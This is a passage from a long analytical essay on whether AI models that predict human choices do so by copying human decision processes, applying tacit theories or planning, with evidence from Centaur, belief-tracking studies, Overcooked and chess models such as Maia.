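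Huh and colleagues think that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Such a model would describe people accurately, but a tacit theory or a planner could do that too. Even complete convergence would therefore not show that networks decide as people do.

Networks can also encode a problem similarly and then process it differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave language models 800 reasoning problems and compared the models' representations on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average similarity was 0.875 in the layers before a model's answer began to take shape and 0.274 in the layers after. The lower similarity in the later layers may partly reflect the models' different vocabularies, since the last layers prepare particular words. The early similarity is also hard to interpret, because in a separate comparison untrained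 networks scored 0.864 with one another, while trained networks scored 0.612.

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) makes the strongest mathematical case for convergence. It considers two networks of similar design that solve the same hard task with no spare units. If the two networks' representations match up to a linear transformation in two successive layers, then their individual units in the earlier layer must also match. A match in the final layer also implies a match in the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable.

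The theorem's guarantee is weaker for networks with spare capacity. Suppose any network that solves a task must use at least 80 units in a certain layer. If the layer has 100 units, at least 80% of them must have a match in the other network. If it has 1,000, the guaranteed share is only 8%. The theorem also applies only to networks that solve the same task. Brains and vision networks both have to recognise objects, so the theorem may help explain why they represent images similarly. It doesn't cover the commuter and the network that predicts her, because getting to work is a different task from predicting how she will do it.

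### Why training might favour something else

A person and a network also work under different limits. Yudkowsky observes that people write some texts over hours or days, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had perhaps 200 successive steps in which to predict each word. A long deliberation won't fit into those steps unless the network finds a shorter way to the same result. But *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that leading language models have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word, partly because they remember more of what they have read. When a person forgets the beginning of a long list because her memory is limited, a network that still has the whole list must predict her forgetting in some other way.

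A network also has to predict millions of people who differ from one another. Suppose 70% of commuters cross the field, and the text gives no clue about whether a particular commuter does. During training, the penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to what happened. A network that copied one typical commuter and gave the field a probability of 95% would have an average penalty of 0.93. That is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each route 50%, and the best prediction, 70% for the field, would get 0.61. The copy could still succeed if the network could adjust it to different tastes and average the results, but the network would then also need to be able to infer from the text which tastes are likely.

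Simple regularities may also be enough to predict most of the training data. If nearly everyone in the records takes the shortest open route, a network can predict them well without representing wet shoes. Training still penalises its mistakes about the few who take a longer route, but the rarer they are, the less pressure there is to learn why they do.

### Predicting people and being one

Yudkowsky argues that predicting people is a different and harder task than being a person. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer could easily choose the primes first and multiply them. A network that receives the product first has to factorise it to predict the primes, which can be practically impossible. Copying the writer's procedure would not help, because the text gives the product before the primes.

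Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. An actress who knows someone well enough may guess which errors he will make and reproduce them on stage without being prone to them herself. In the same way, Stich can predict that Nichols will forget to carry because he knows Nichols has this fault, even if he doesn't share it. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if networks trained this way came to think as people do.

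One reply to his post objects that his examples show that the task keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, which is a separate claim from his conclusion that networks are not imitators. Another points out that if the question is whether networks think differently, the task being different matters more than it being harder.

The prime number example shows that a predictor often needs abilities its target did not use. But most of the extra difficulty is in inferring the target's situation, knowledge and intentions from incomplete evidence. In the error bound, this difficulty concerns the inputs. Once a network has inferred that the commuter is late and hates wet shoes, it still has to work out what the commuter will choose, and a human-like process could do that. Yudkowsky expects the inference to be the larger part of the work. He may be right, but this doesn't settle how the network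 does the rest.

### Two senses of "simulator"

In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling networks trained to predict text "simulators" and compared them to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how a physical system develops from its current state, or how likely each development is. Similarly, a network takes the start of a text and assigns probabilities to the next word. A user can make a scene unfold by repeatedly choosing a word and adding it to the text. People who worried about advanced AI had mostly imagined agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions or tools that perform set tasks. According to janus, a text predictor is none of these by nature, though it can produce text in which any of them appears.

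The scene may contain characters with beliefs and plans, which janus calls *simulacra*. Their goals are not the network's goals. The same network can continue a story for both a thief and the detective chasing him, and can make either one clever or foolish.

In janus's sense, "simulator" describes what a network can produce, while philosophers use "simulation" for a way of producing it. A network that wrote realistic stories about commuters using only a tacit theory of them would be a simulator in janus's sense, but it would not simulate anyone in Goldman's. Conversely, a system that used a copy of human decision machinery to answer a question about a commuter, but never continued a scene, would simulate only in Goldman's sense. Calling language models simulators therefore does not imply that they meet the resemblance requirement.

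The distinction between a network and the characters it writes clarifies where to look for resemblance. A network that can write both a thief and a detective can't, as a whole, resemble either one, so researchers have to compare a person's decision-making with the process inside the network that produces one character's choice.

### When a network has choices of its own

Companies usually train a language model further before releasing it as an assistant. It learns to answer questions, give advice and refuse some requests, so it now makes choices of its own. According to one reply to Yudkowsky's post, this further training had made the abilities of networks trained only to predict human text an academic question by 2024.

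An assistant is closer to the neighbour's position than an untrained network is, because it has decision machinery that it could also use for prediction. Suppose it has learned to give cautious advice and would tell the commuter to take the road. If it uses the same machinery to predict what commuters do, it will overestimate how many take the road. This egocentric error would arise because the assistant's machinery differs from the commuters'.

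Such an error could also arise if training an assistant to recommend the road made cautious words more probable everywhere, including in predictions, without the network using its own choice to predict other people's. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to change the assistant's preference on one matter and see whether its predictions about other people changed only on that matter.

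### What each option predicts

| What the network uses | Likely errors | Unfamiliar cases | Internal structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the human process | Mistakes about the target's situation or tastes | Good for people, poor for agents unlike them | Steps that correspond to those in human decisions |
| Tacit theory | False or missing generalisations about people | Good only where the generalisations still hold | Stored information about how people behave |
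| General planner with estimates of goals and biases | Treats habits and unmodelled biases as sensible choices | Good for any agent whose goals and limits it can estimate | Separate parts for goals, biases and the search for a plan |
| An assistant's own decision machinery | Predictions lean towards the assistant's own choices | Worse the more the target differs from the assistant | The same parts drive its choices and its predictions |

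Stich and Nichols's test, which checks whether a predictor misses quirks it has no information about, needs changes before it can work on a network. A language model's training data probably includes descriptions of the endowment effect, so the model could use a tacit theory to predict the prices mug owners will ask. Researchers would need a quirk that nobody has written about. Even a network that had copied the human process would have that quirk only if the quirk's effects had shaped the training data, or if it followed from other parts of the process that the network had learned.

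Researchers can, however, examine and alter a network's internals much more freely than a brain's. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) warns that predicting people's choices does not explain the process behind them, but cites other networks trained on behaviour that have recovered known memory structures and planning mechanisms. Suppose that weakening one part of a network lowered the prices it predicted for mugs, lottery tickets and old cars that people already owned. This would be evidence that the network has a single mechanism for attachment rather than several separate ones. It would not show whether the network had copied the human mechanism or learned a well-organised theory of it, since a theory could also store attachment in one place. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare the order and content of the network's steps with those of a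 person making the same decision, and psychologists do not yet agree on what the person's steps are.

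## Networks that predict human choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices, as a step towards a unified theory of the human mind. Its training data, Psych-101, consists of 160 psychology experiments written out as plain text. Each document covers one participant's session, with the instructions, what the person saw and every choice the person made. The dataset holds about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

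Centaur is built on Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers. Training left these numbers fixed and adjusted only a newly added set, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training penalised only wrong predictions of participants' responses, so it did not teach Centaur to predict the instructions.

### How accurate Centaur is

Binz and colleagues held out 10% of participants for testing. They scored each model with the same logarithmic penalty as in the commuter example, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for a set of cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Roughly speaking, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models.

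Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, but the comparison put those models at a disadvantage because each had to use the same parameter values for every participant. Researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*.

The researchers also tried experiments that differed from anything in the training data.

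| Experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step task with magic carpets | The story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| "Maggie's farm" | A third option to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law-school test | The whole subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Psychologists designed the two-step task to separate two ways of deciding. In the usual version, a player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket normally flies to its own planet, but 30% of the time it goes to the other one. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may have treasure, and the chance of treasure changes gradually. Suppose rocket A makes its rare trip to B's planet and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats rewarded choices will pick A again, while one who plans will switch to B, which usually goes to that planet. When Binz and colleagues let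 Centaur play by itself, its simulated players included repeaters, planners and mixtures of the two, as human players do. This spread doesn't show whether Centaur has a copy of human decision machinery or a tacit theory that sorts players into types, because either would produce it.

In another experiment, some people predicted the moves of humans in four economic games, and others predicted the moves of an artificial agent whose behaviour had similar statistics. People predicted humans better than the artificial agent, and so did Centaur, which was right 64% of the time about humans and 35% of the time about the agent. A copy of the human process should show this pattern, because it should do badly on agents unlike people. The result is also evidence against Centaur being a general planner. However, Centaur was trained to give the answers that participants give, including wrong ones. A network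 that matched those answers by any method would also be worse at predicting artificial agents.

### Predicting a player and playing alone

A model can predict a player's next choice without being able to play. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these rates swap halfway through. Predicting that players will repeat their last choice is right on most trials, but a model that played by this rule would mostly keep choosing the same option after the swap.

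Centaur had some of this weakness. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. Llama switched more convincingly. A standard learning model, not people, generated the choices in this test, so the test compares Centaur with human players only indirectly.

The other two tests used human data. In the *horizon task*, people try the less promising option more often when they have many choices left, since they can still use what they learn. Centaur's own play did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had found that it explored about as much as people in the same task and earned a similar score (54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people). Both findings could be true, because a player can explore as much as people do on average without considering how many choices remain. In the third test, players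 had to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changed. Centaur, which had not been trained on this task, made many more mistakes than people.

Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, found a similar gap in Minitaur, a version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters. With six choices left instead of one, people picked the less familiar option 10 percentage points more often. Given the same histories, Minitaur and seven other models predicted changes of between −0.5 and 2.6 points. The comparison used only six participants, but it shows that the problem also occurs when models work from real human histories, not only when they play alone.

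A good copy of the human process should be able to play as people do. This is a stricter test than it looks. In training, Centaur always received a real person's earlier choices as input. When it plays alone, its later choices build on its own earlier ones, and one odd choice produces a history that no person would have produced. A slightly inaccurate copy could therefore drift far from human behaviour.

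Centaur's simulated participants are still close enough to people to be useful. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments in which participants chose between pairs of options, and Centaur simulated 25 participants for each experiment. The agents built theories from the results. The researchers checked these theories against ten experiments on people and report that theories formed this way can generalise to humans.

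### Whether the models use the task

A participant who has pressed the left key ten times will probably press it again, and a model can learn this pattern without any information about what the keys do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, by Xie and Zhu (2025), raised the possibility that Centaur relies on such patterns. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes a second critique, published in January 2026, in which researchers also argue that Centaur learned statistical shortcuts from its training data. Across the two critiques, researchers removed the instructions, replaced them with misleading ones, or left only the participant's earlier choices. Centaur kept much of its accuracy when they removed the instructions or left only the choices.

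Removing the instructions is a weak test, because a reader can often work them out from the rest of the transcript. In one transcript, the participant sees a big white square, presses R, and learns that the correct category is R. After a few such lines, a reader could tell that the task is to sort shapes.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* describes a more thorough test than the critiques, which had each covered only four experiments. Oh and Gobet trained smaller models on Psych-101 and removed information step by step in 27 experiments. They scored the remaining accuracy on a scale where 1 is the model's full accuracy and 0 is chance. Without the instructions, the average score was 0.84. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "some points", it fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices, it was −0.26. Predicting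 from earlier choices alone had worked in two of the tasks the critics chose, but it fails on average across the 27 experiments.

The models had trained on complete transcripts, so some of the drop may have occurred because the edited ones were unfamiliar. A model trained only on sequences of choices might do better than −0.26. A second test avoids this problem by changing only the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects, and shuffling the sets hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer depended on the person's last answer, so shuffling changed the predictions, as it should.

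Centaur also seems to use the task in a field far from its training. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues applied Centaur to nine studies of how programmers read code. Centaur matched the programmers' answers better than Llama did, relied less on their earlier answers, and gained more from information about the task. This makes it unlikely that Centaur takes the crudest shortcut of ignoring the task, but a copy, a theory and a planner would all have to use the task, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

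### Whether matching choices means matching processes

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) object in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* that Centaur never takes part in an experiment. They imagine a demon that can describe exactly what any agent is doing in any task. The demon sees two different tasks when people play a gambling game and then sort cards, but it sees the same task twice when Centaur predicts both, because each time Centaur reads the start of a story and predicts how it continues. The same holds for every pair of Centaur's 160 experiments.

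This is a fair objection to the idea that Centaur performs 160 different tasks, but it bears less on how Centaur makes its predictions. The neighbour who watches the commuter is also only following a story about somebody else, and he may do so by running his own decision-making process. Describing his task as "predicting the commuter" leaves open whether he simulates her.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, by Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, compares Centaur with theories of how people play the two-step task. On these theories, a player with limited memory updates the value of an option after each reward, works out where each first choice is likely to lead, and remembers what happened between that choice and the reward. The paper credits Centaur only with remembering those events, and gives it 0.42 out of 1 for overall plausibility as a model of the mind.

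The point about memory is convincing. Centaur can look back over an entire transcript, whereas a person can hold about three or four items in mind. O'Grady (2025), in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*, reports that critics noted its superhuman recall of digits and reaction times. The other two judgements are less secure. According to the paper, Centaur can't learn from each reward because its adjustable numbers stay fixed during the game. But a network can keep a running estimate in its internal activity as it reads. Whether Centaur also calculates where the rockets will go depends on what it learned, and the paper bases its answer on the general design of such networks without looking for the calculation inside Centaur.

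Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to match Centaur's accuracy with five general language models. They described the game's rewards to the models but did not train them on human choices. The models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69). But when the researchers withheld reward information about the current trial, the two models they retested scored 0.67 and 0.69. Human players learn the reward only after choosing, so these models came close to Centaur only with information that the players lacked. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the paper's main point, that matching people's choices does not show that a model chooses by the same process.

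Binz and colleagues' paper on Centaur gives an example of how a network can help researchers find a plausible human process even if it doesn't use that process itself. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The researchers used a language model to generate a hypothesis, which was that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and this rule did not, and found people choosing a product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. They replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the resulting one-line formula predicted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

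### Centaur and the brain

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal states with brain scans of 94 people playing the two-step task. They used the states to predict activity in each region of the brain, and tested the predictions on scans they had held out. Centaur's states predicted the activity better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. A second comparison used scans of five people who each read 1,000 sentences. Centaur again did slightly better, but the difference was barely significant, and only when the researchers pooled the network's layers.

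Such a match can arise without a shared process. Suppose a brain region becomes more active whenever a player finds treasure. Any network that registers whether the player found treasure will help predict that region's activity, whatever it does with the information. Da Pelo and colleagues make a similar argument and note that the difference between Centaur and Llama shrinks in the deeper layers.

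Their own brain experiment is a weaker objection. They showed general language models an example list of activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to produce a similar list for each decision in the game. The lists resembled the human ones, but a model could achieve this by repeating the example, since some regions are usually more active than others. Centaur had to predict how each region's activity changed from one moment to the next, which a fixed list could not do. Centaur's brain results suggest that it tracks some of the same events as a human player, which a good theory of players would also have to do.

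### What much smaller models achieve

Centaur's size matters little for predicting choices in the experiments it trained on. Oh and Gobet found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, predicted new participants in those experiments as well as Centaur did, if training could change enough of the parameters added to it. Across eight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the average penalty ranged only from 0.51 to 0.54.

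On 18 new experiments, the same models scored between 0.79 and 1.03, and larger ones did better. A general language model with 14 billion parameters and no training on Psych-101 scored 0.87. Only three of the fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained beat it, though most of the fourteen were much smaller.

A copy of human decision machinery should keep its advantage in new experiments. Most of the small models apparently learned regularities that hold within particular kinds of experiment, which is closer to a collection of local theories than to such a copy. Centaur did better. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested it on tasks outside its training data and found that it fitted people's choices about 0.28 standard deviations better than before its training. It must have learned something general about how people respond, whether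 as a process or as a theory.

### Acting well and predicting people

A network that predicted people by running its own decision machinery would have to decide as people do. Hou's benchmark is relevant because it gives models the same kind of request in two settings. The model receives the state of a task and a list of permitted responses, and assigns each response a probability. In one setting, the history is the model's own and it earns rewards. In the other, the history belongs to a human participant, and Hou scores the probability the model gave to that person's next response. In effect, the second setting treats the model's own choice in the participant's position as a prediction of the participant's choice.

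In the Mouselab task, players look for the best route through a map of hidden rewards. They can uncover the rewards one at a time and stop whenever they like. Human players had to pay for each look, but the models did not. Uncovering everything would have earned a model 17.55 points, and choosing at random earned 7.01. Qwen3.5, a general model, uncovered nearly everything and earned 17.40, but it was much worse than random guessing at predicting people. Four models, including Minitaur and Laya, stopped immediately in all 23,750 rounds and earned nothing, yet Laya ranked second of seven at predicting people.

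Despite its rank, Laya had a penalty of 1.72, worse than the 1.63 that a model would have scored by giving every option the same probability. Only one of the seven open models beat 1.63, and only slightly. A model whose probabilities are almost even can score close to 1.63 and still choose the same option every time. "Stop" was also always listed first, so the four models may simply have favoured whichever option came first.

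Qwen's result is more informative. Qwen did what was sensible when looking was free, whereas people had been saving money. A predictor who ignored the cost of looking would make the same mistake with any method, so the mistake is partly about the target's situation.

In the card-sorting task, a model called Nox made the most correct choices of the seven models (32%) but predicted people's choices worse than guessing did. Minitaur predicted people best and chose correctly 28% of the time. But when Hou made every model take its most probable option, Minitaur also made the most correct choices, at 34%. In the horizon task, Nox both performed best and predicted people best. The model that performs a task best therefore may not predict people best, but how far the two abilities differ depends on the task and on how researchers turn a model's probabilities into choices.

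Hou's memory results show that a human-like pattern can be misleading, because a model can evidently produce one without copying human memory. When people had to learn the right response to six pictures instead of two, their accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points. Minitaur's accuracy fell by a similar amount, but so did that of Intern-Decision, which was trained to return quick decisions, not to imitate participants. Nox's accuracy fell by only 5 points.

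### Assuming that people are rational

Most language models are not specially trained on psychology experiments. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, by comparing their predictions with a large record of people's choices between gambles. In *expected value theory*, a person picks the option that pays most on average. The models' predictions fit this theory more closely than people's actual choices did.

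Suppose people can choose between a certain $20 and a 50% chance of $50. Many would take the $20, but a predictor who relies on expected value will say that they take the gamble, because it is worth $25 on average.

The researchers also asked the models to infer what people wanted from what they had chosen. Here the models' inferences closely matched those of human observers. When people interpret others' choices, they tend to assume those choices were rational, even though they often don't choose rationally themselves. The models therefore resembled people interpreting choices more than people making them.

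This favours goal-based inference, or a theory that includes the rationality principle, over a copy of the process by which people choose. One might also expect it from training on text, since much of that text is people explaining what other people do. But if the models would themselves pick the option with the higher expected value, they may instead have been making an egocentric error. The study found the same tendency when models predicted people and when they played the part of people, so it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

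All five models are now old, and the evidence about newer ones is less direct. Binz and colleagues (2026) collected 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and measured how well various open models predicted them. Models that had only been pretrained improved from one generation to the next. The further training that turns them into assistants made them worse at predicting people, and this effect has grown. In Alibaba's Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The effect was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning.

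The researchers suggest that pretrained models learn people's shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. They cite earlier work in which human-like biases gave way to more rational behaviour in newer models. They also tested whether assistants had only become too confident in the right predictions, and found that this could not be the whole explanation. If they are right about the cause, recent assistants should overestimate people's rationality at least as much as the 2024 models did. But they did not ask the models to interpret other people's choices or separate errors towards rationality from other errors.

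Some recent assistants still predict people well on at least some tasks. In Hou's tests, Claude Haiku 5.5, which can reason before it answers, scored 0.39 on the horizon task, slightly better than a learning model fitted to human players (0.40). On a task with expert ratings, it scored 0.21, while the human-based reference scored 0.19. Such an assistant might predict people by reasoning explicitly about how they differ from itself, which would be theory-based prediction.

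### How a network keeps track of a false belief

Researchers can also look for the process directly. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues gave a version of Llama 3 stories in which two characters act without seeing each other. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers asked the model what each character believed about each container, then copied pieces of its internal activity from one story into another to see which pieces changed the answer.

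They found that the network gives each character, object and content a tag that records its place in the story, such as "first character" or "second object". At the word "beer", it stores the tags for Bob and the bottle together. When asked what Bob thinks is in the bottle, the network uses those two tags to find the matching record, then follows it back to the word "beer". If the story includes the fact that Carla can see Bob, the network creates another tag for this relation. When asked about Carla's beliefs, it uses that tag to fetch what Bob did.

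This looks more like a tacit theory than a simulation. The network keeps a record of who did what and applies the rule that people know about the things they can see. Nothing in the mechanism corresponds to putting oneself in Carla's position and finding out what one would believe. A simulation theorist could answer that the network has only selected the pretend inputs, as the blind neighbour did when he worked out that the commuter could not see the locked gate. The stories end with a question about belief, so they don't show how the network would go on to predict which drink Carla would serve.

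Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, studied networks on a larger scale by breaking their activity into small features and grouping those that responded to the same tasks. They found 270 groups in one small model, including one that responds to contradictions between two statements. When the researchers altered a group's activity, the network's output tended to change in the way the group's description suggested. Similar groups appeared in other models.

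The activity of these groups was a better predictor of brain activity in people following ordinary language than the usual measures of a network's state were. The match was closest in the areas of the cortex that combine information from several sources. Sun and colleagues say that their comparison does not imply "biological equivalence". It also concerns language comprehension, which a network needs whether it predicts a speaker by copying her, by applying a theory or by reasoning from her goals.

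They came closer to decisions when they returned to the two-step task. They identified possible strategies from the groups that were active while language models simulated players, and used these strategies to revise a standard model of how people play. The revised model fitted new human data better. As with Centaur and the expert ratings, the network yielded a useful hypothesis about people, which the human data supported. But a network could contain traces of a strategy either because it was following that strategy or because it had recognised it in the player, and better predictions of human players do not distinguish between these explanations.

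## Experiments that vary how much the network resembles its target

Researchers can test the resemblance requirement more directly by changing how closely a predictor resembles its target and measuring whether its predictions improve. This is hard to do cleanly because the usual way to make a network more like people is to train it on records of what people do, which also gives it more information about them. Similarly, if the neighbour predicts the commuter better after walking to the station with her for a year, he may have picked up her habits himself or may only have learned what they are. The most informative experiments change the resemblance while keeping the information about the target the same.

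### Expecting a partner like oneself

In the video game Overcooked, two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version with five kitchen layouts for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward.

Researchers often train game-playing networks by *self-play*, in which a network plays against copies of itself and learns from the results. Networks trained this way have beaten experts at games such as Go, although people don't play as the networks do. Carroll and colleagues explain why the same method can fail when players have to cooperate. In a competitive game, a network that chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly is planning for the worst case, so an opponent's mistake can only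 help it. In a cooperative game, it may choose a move that earns 8 points if its partner replies perfectly, but they may both get only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a group of three networks that practised together. They trained another agent to play with a model of a person, which had learned from about eight recorded games between people in each layout. They used the remaining games, a similar number, to train a second model that stood in for a person in simulated tests. The self-play and group-trained agents did very well with partners like themselves but much worse with the second model. The agent trained with the first model did better with the second model than those agents did.

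Sixty people then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model earned more than the other two agents in three layouts and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, it did significantly better than both. But the researchers had left out 41 games in which players did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be obstructing the agent on purpose. When they put these games back, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

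The agents' failures looked like egocentric errors. In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, while people used both. It sometimes waited for soup from the top pot while its partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would circle in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Training had shaped these agents' actions to suit partners who behaved like them, but the agents did not work out what their partners would do. Carroll and colleagues also used each network's own choices as predictions of what people would do in the same position. The self-play networks predicted people badly, and the models trained on human games did much better.

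This shows the harm in treating oneself as a model of someone different, but it doesn't show that a good predictor has to resemble people. The human model was a small network that took a list of hand-picked facts as input, such as where the nearest onion was. It sometimes got stuck, so the researchers had it take a random action whenever it stayed in the same place for too long. It probably predicted people better because it had learned from their games, not because it made decisions the way they did.

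The agent that practised with the human model may also have benefited from more varied practice, as well as from learning how people play. The model behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent met a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because the agents trained in a group should also have been more adaptable, yet they still did badly with people. A planning program that could make a new plan from any situation, but always expected its partner to act optimally, also did badly with people.

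Later work suggests that variety among practice partners matters more than earlier researchers thought. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that practised with artificial partners that followed many conventions. When 25 people played with it in the ring-shaped kitchen, their average score was higher than the 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. But variety helps only if it includes what the human partner wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup. An agent whose varied practice partners had all made onion soup still added onions, which made the soup worthless.

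More recent agents, such as the one in *CooT* (2025), try to learn about their partner during the game. Such an agent doesn't need to resemble its partner at the start, as long as it can quickly learn how the partner plays. In the *CooT* study, people played with seven different agents in each of three kitchens.

### Predicting chess moves

Chess allows a more precise test, because websites have recorded billions of games and give every player a rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) took positions from games on the site Lichess and measured how often different programs chose the move the player had made. They did this for players in nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. The average rating on Lichess is about 1500.

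Stockfish, a traditional chess program, searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions with rules that experts devised. It matched between 33% and 41% of people's moves, depending on how far ahead it searched. Leela, which combines search with a neural network trained by self-play, matched at most 46%. The researchers then trained networks of the same general design as Leela's on human games, using 12 million games for each rating band. These networks, called Maia, matched up to 52.9%.

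Since Maia and Leela have similar networks, most of Maia's advantage must come from learning from people's games or from not searching. Each Maia network was best at predicting players close to the level it had trained on. The one trained on 1900-rated players matched 52.9% of their moves but only 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. We would expect this if prediction requires resemblance, but each network had also trained on the most games by players of the level it predicted best, so the result could be due to either resemblance or more information about those players.

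In one respect, Maia is less like a person than the other programs are. People look ahead at least some of the time, whereas Maia chooses a move directly from the position. Yet when the researchers added a short search, Maia's accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, showed that the result depends on how far the search can move away from human play. Suppose a human-trained network gives a tempting capture a probability of 60% and a quiet defensive move 40%. A search then estimates that the player would win 30% of the time after the capture and 70% after the defence. One way to combine the two is

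P(move) ∝ P(move according to the human-trained network) × exp(value of move ÷ λ),

where λ sets how closely the result stays to human play. If λ is 10, the defence has a probability of 41%, almost the same as before. If λ is 1, it has 50%, and if λ is 0.2, it has 83%. Jacob and colleagues used a rule of this form for the board game Diplomacy. For chess and the board game Go, they used a standard search method that has a similar effect.

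The table shows how often they predicted the right move with no search, with the best setting they tried, and with the setting that strayed furthest from human play.

| Players predicted | No search | Best setting | Least close to human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
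| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

This experiment separates the effect of planning from the effect of information, because the network was the same with and without search and learned nothing more about people. A little planning improved the predictions slightly, by about one percentage point for chess players rated 1900 and 0.2 points for those rated 1100. The gain was largest for the strongest players, who presumably plan further ahead themselves.

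Search made a bigger difference to how well the network played. Without it, the Maia network trained on 1900-rated players was hundreds of rating points weaker than those players, although it predicted their moves better than any earlier program. With search, it could beat the original version in more than 90% of games and still predict people's moves better. Matching single moves is therefore an incomplete test of resemblance. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adds that move matching does not capture how much people's play naturally varies.

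*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a program that goes further in copying people by searching for longer in positions where a person would think for longer. Against opponents rated between 1000 and 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 rating points on average. But *Chessformer* (2026), by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, reports that search raised the share of human moves Allie predicted only from 55.7% to 55.9%. A better network design improved prediction more than search did, since the paper's own network, Maia-3, predicted 57.1% of the same moves without any search and with less than a quarter as many parameters.

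Planning may still be important, because a network can learn to look ahead without a separate search program. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence that a network from the Leela project does this as it processes a position. If Maia-3 does too, it already plans without a search, and adding one changes only how much it plans.

### Predicting the strongest players

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) is the clearest test of whether search helps predict very strong players. The program starts with the 16 moves to which Maia-3 assigns the highest probabilities. Stockfish scores each move, and a small network uses the scores to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. To measure the scores' contribution, Carlson trained pairs of these small networks on the same games and in the same way, one with the scores and one without. He did the same for Go, using different programs. The table shows how much the scores reduced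 the average logarithmic penalty.

| Players predicted | Improvement from search |
|---|---|
| Chess, 2800–2900 | 2.3% |
| Chess, 2900–3000 | 5.1% |
| Chess, above 3000 | 9.6% |
| Go, amateurs of 5–6 dan | −0.1% |
| Go, amateurs of 7 dan or higher | 0.0% |
| Go, professionals in 2014–15 | 1.8% |
| Go, professionals in 2025 | 2.2% |

In chess, the network without the scores improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, although it had trained on many more games by strong players. The extra data about the targets therefore explains little of the improvement. The final version of the program, trained on more games, predicted 66.1% of moves in fast games by players rated above 3000, compared with 60.1% for Maia-3.

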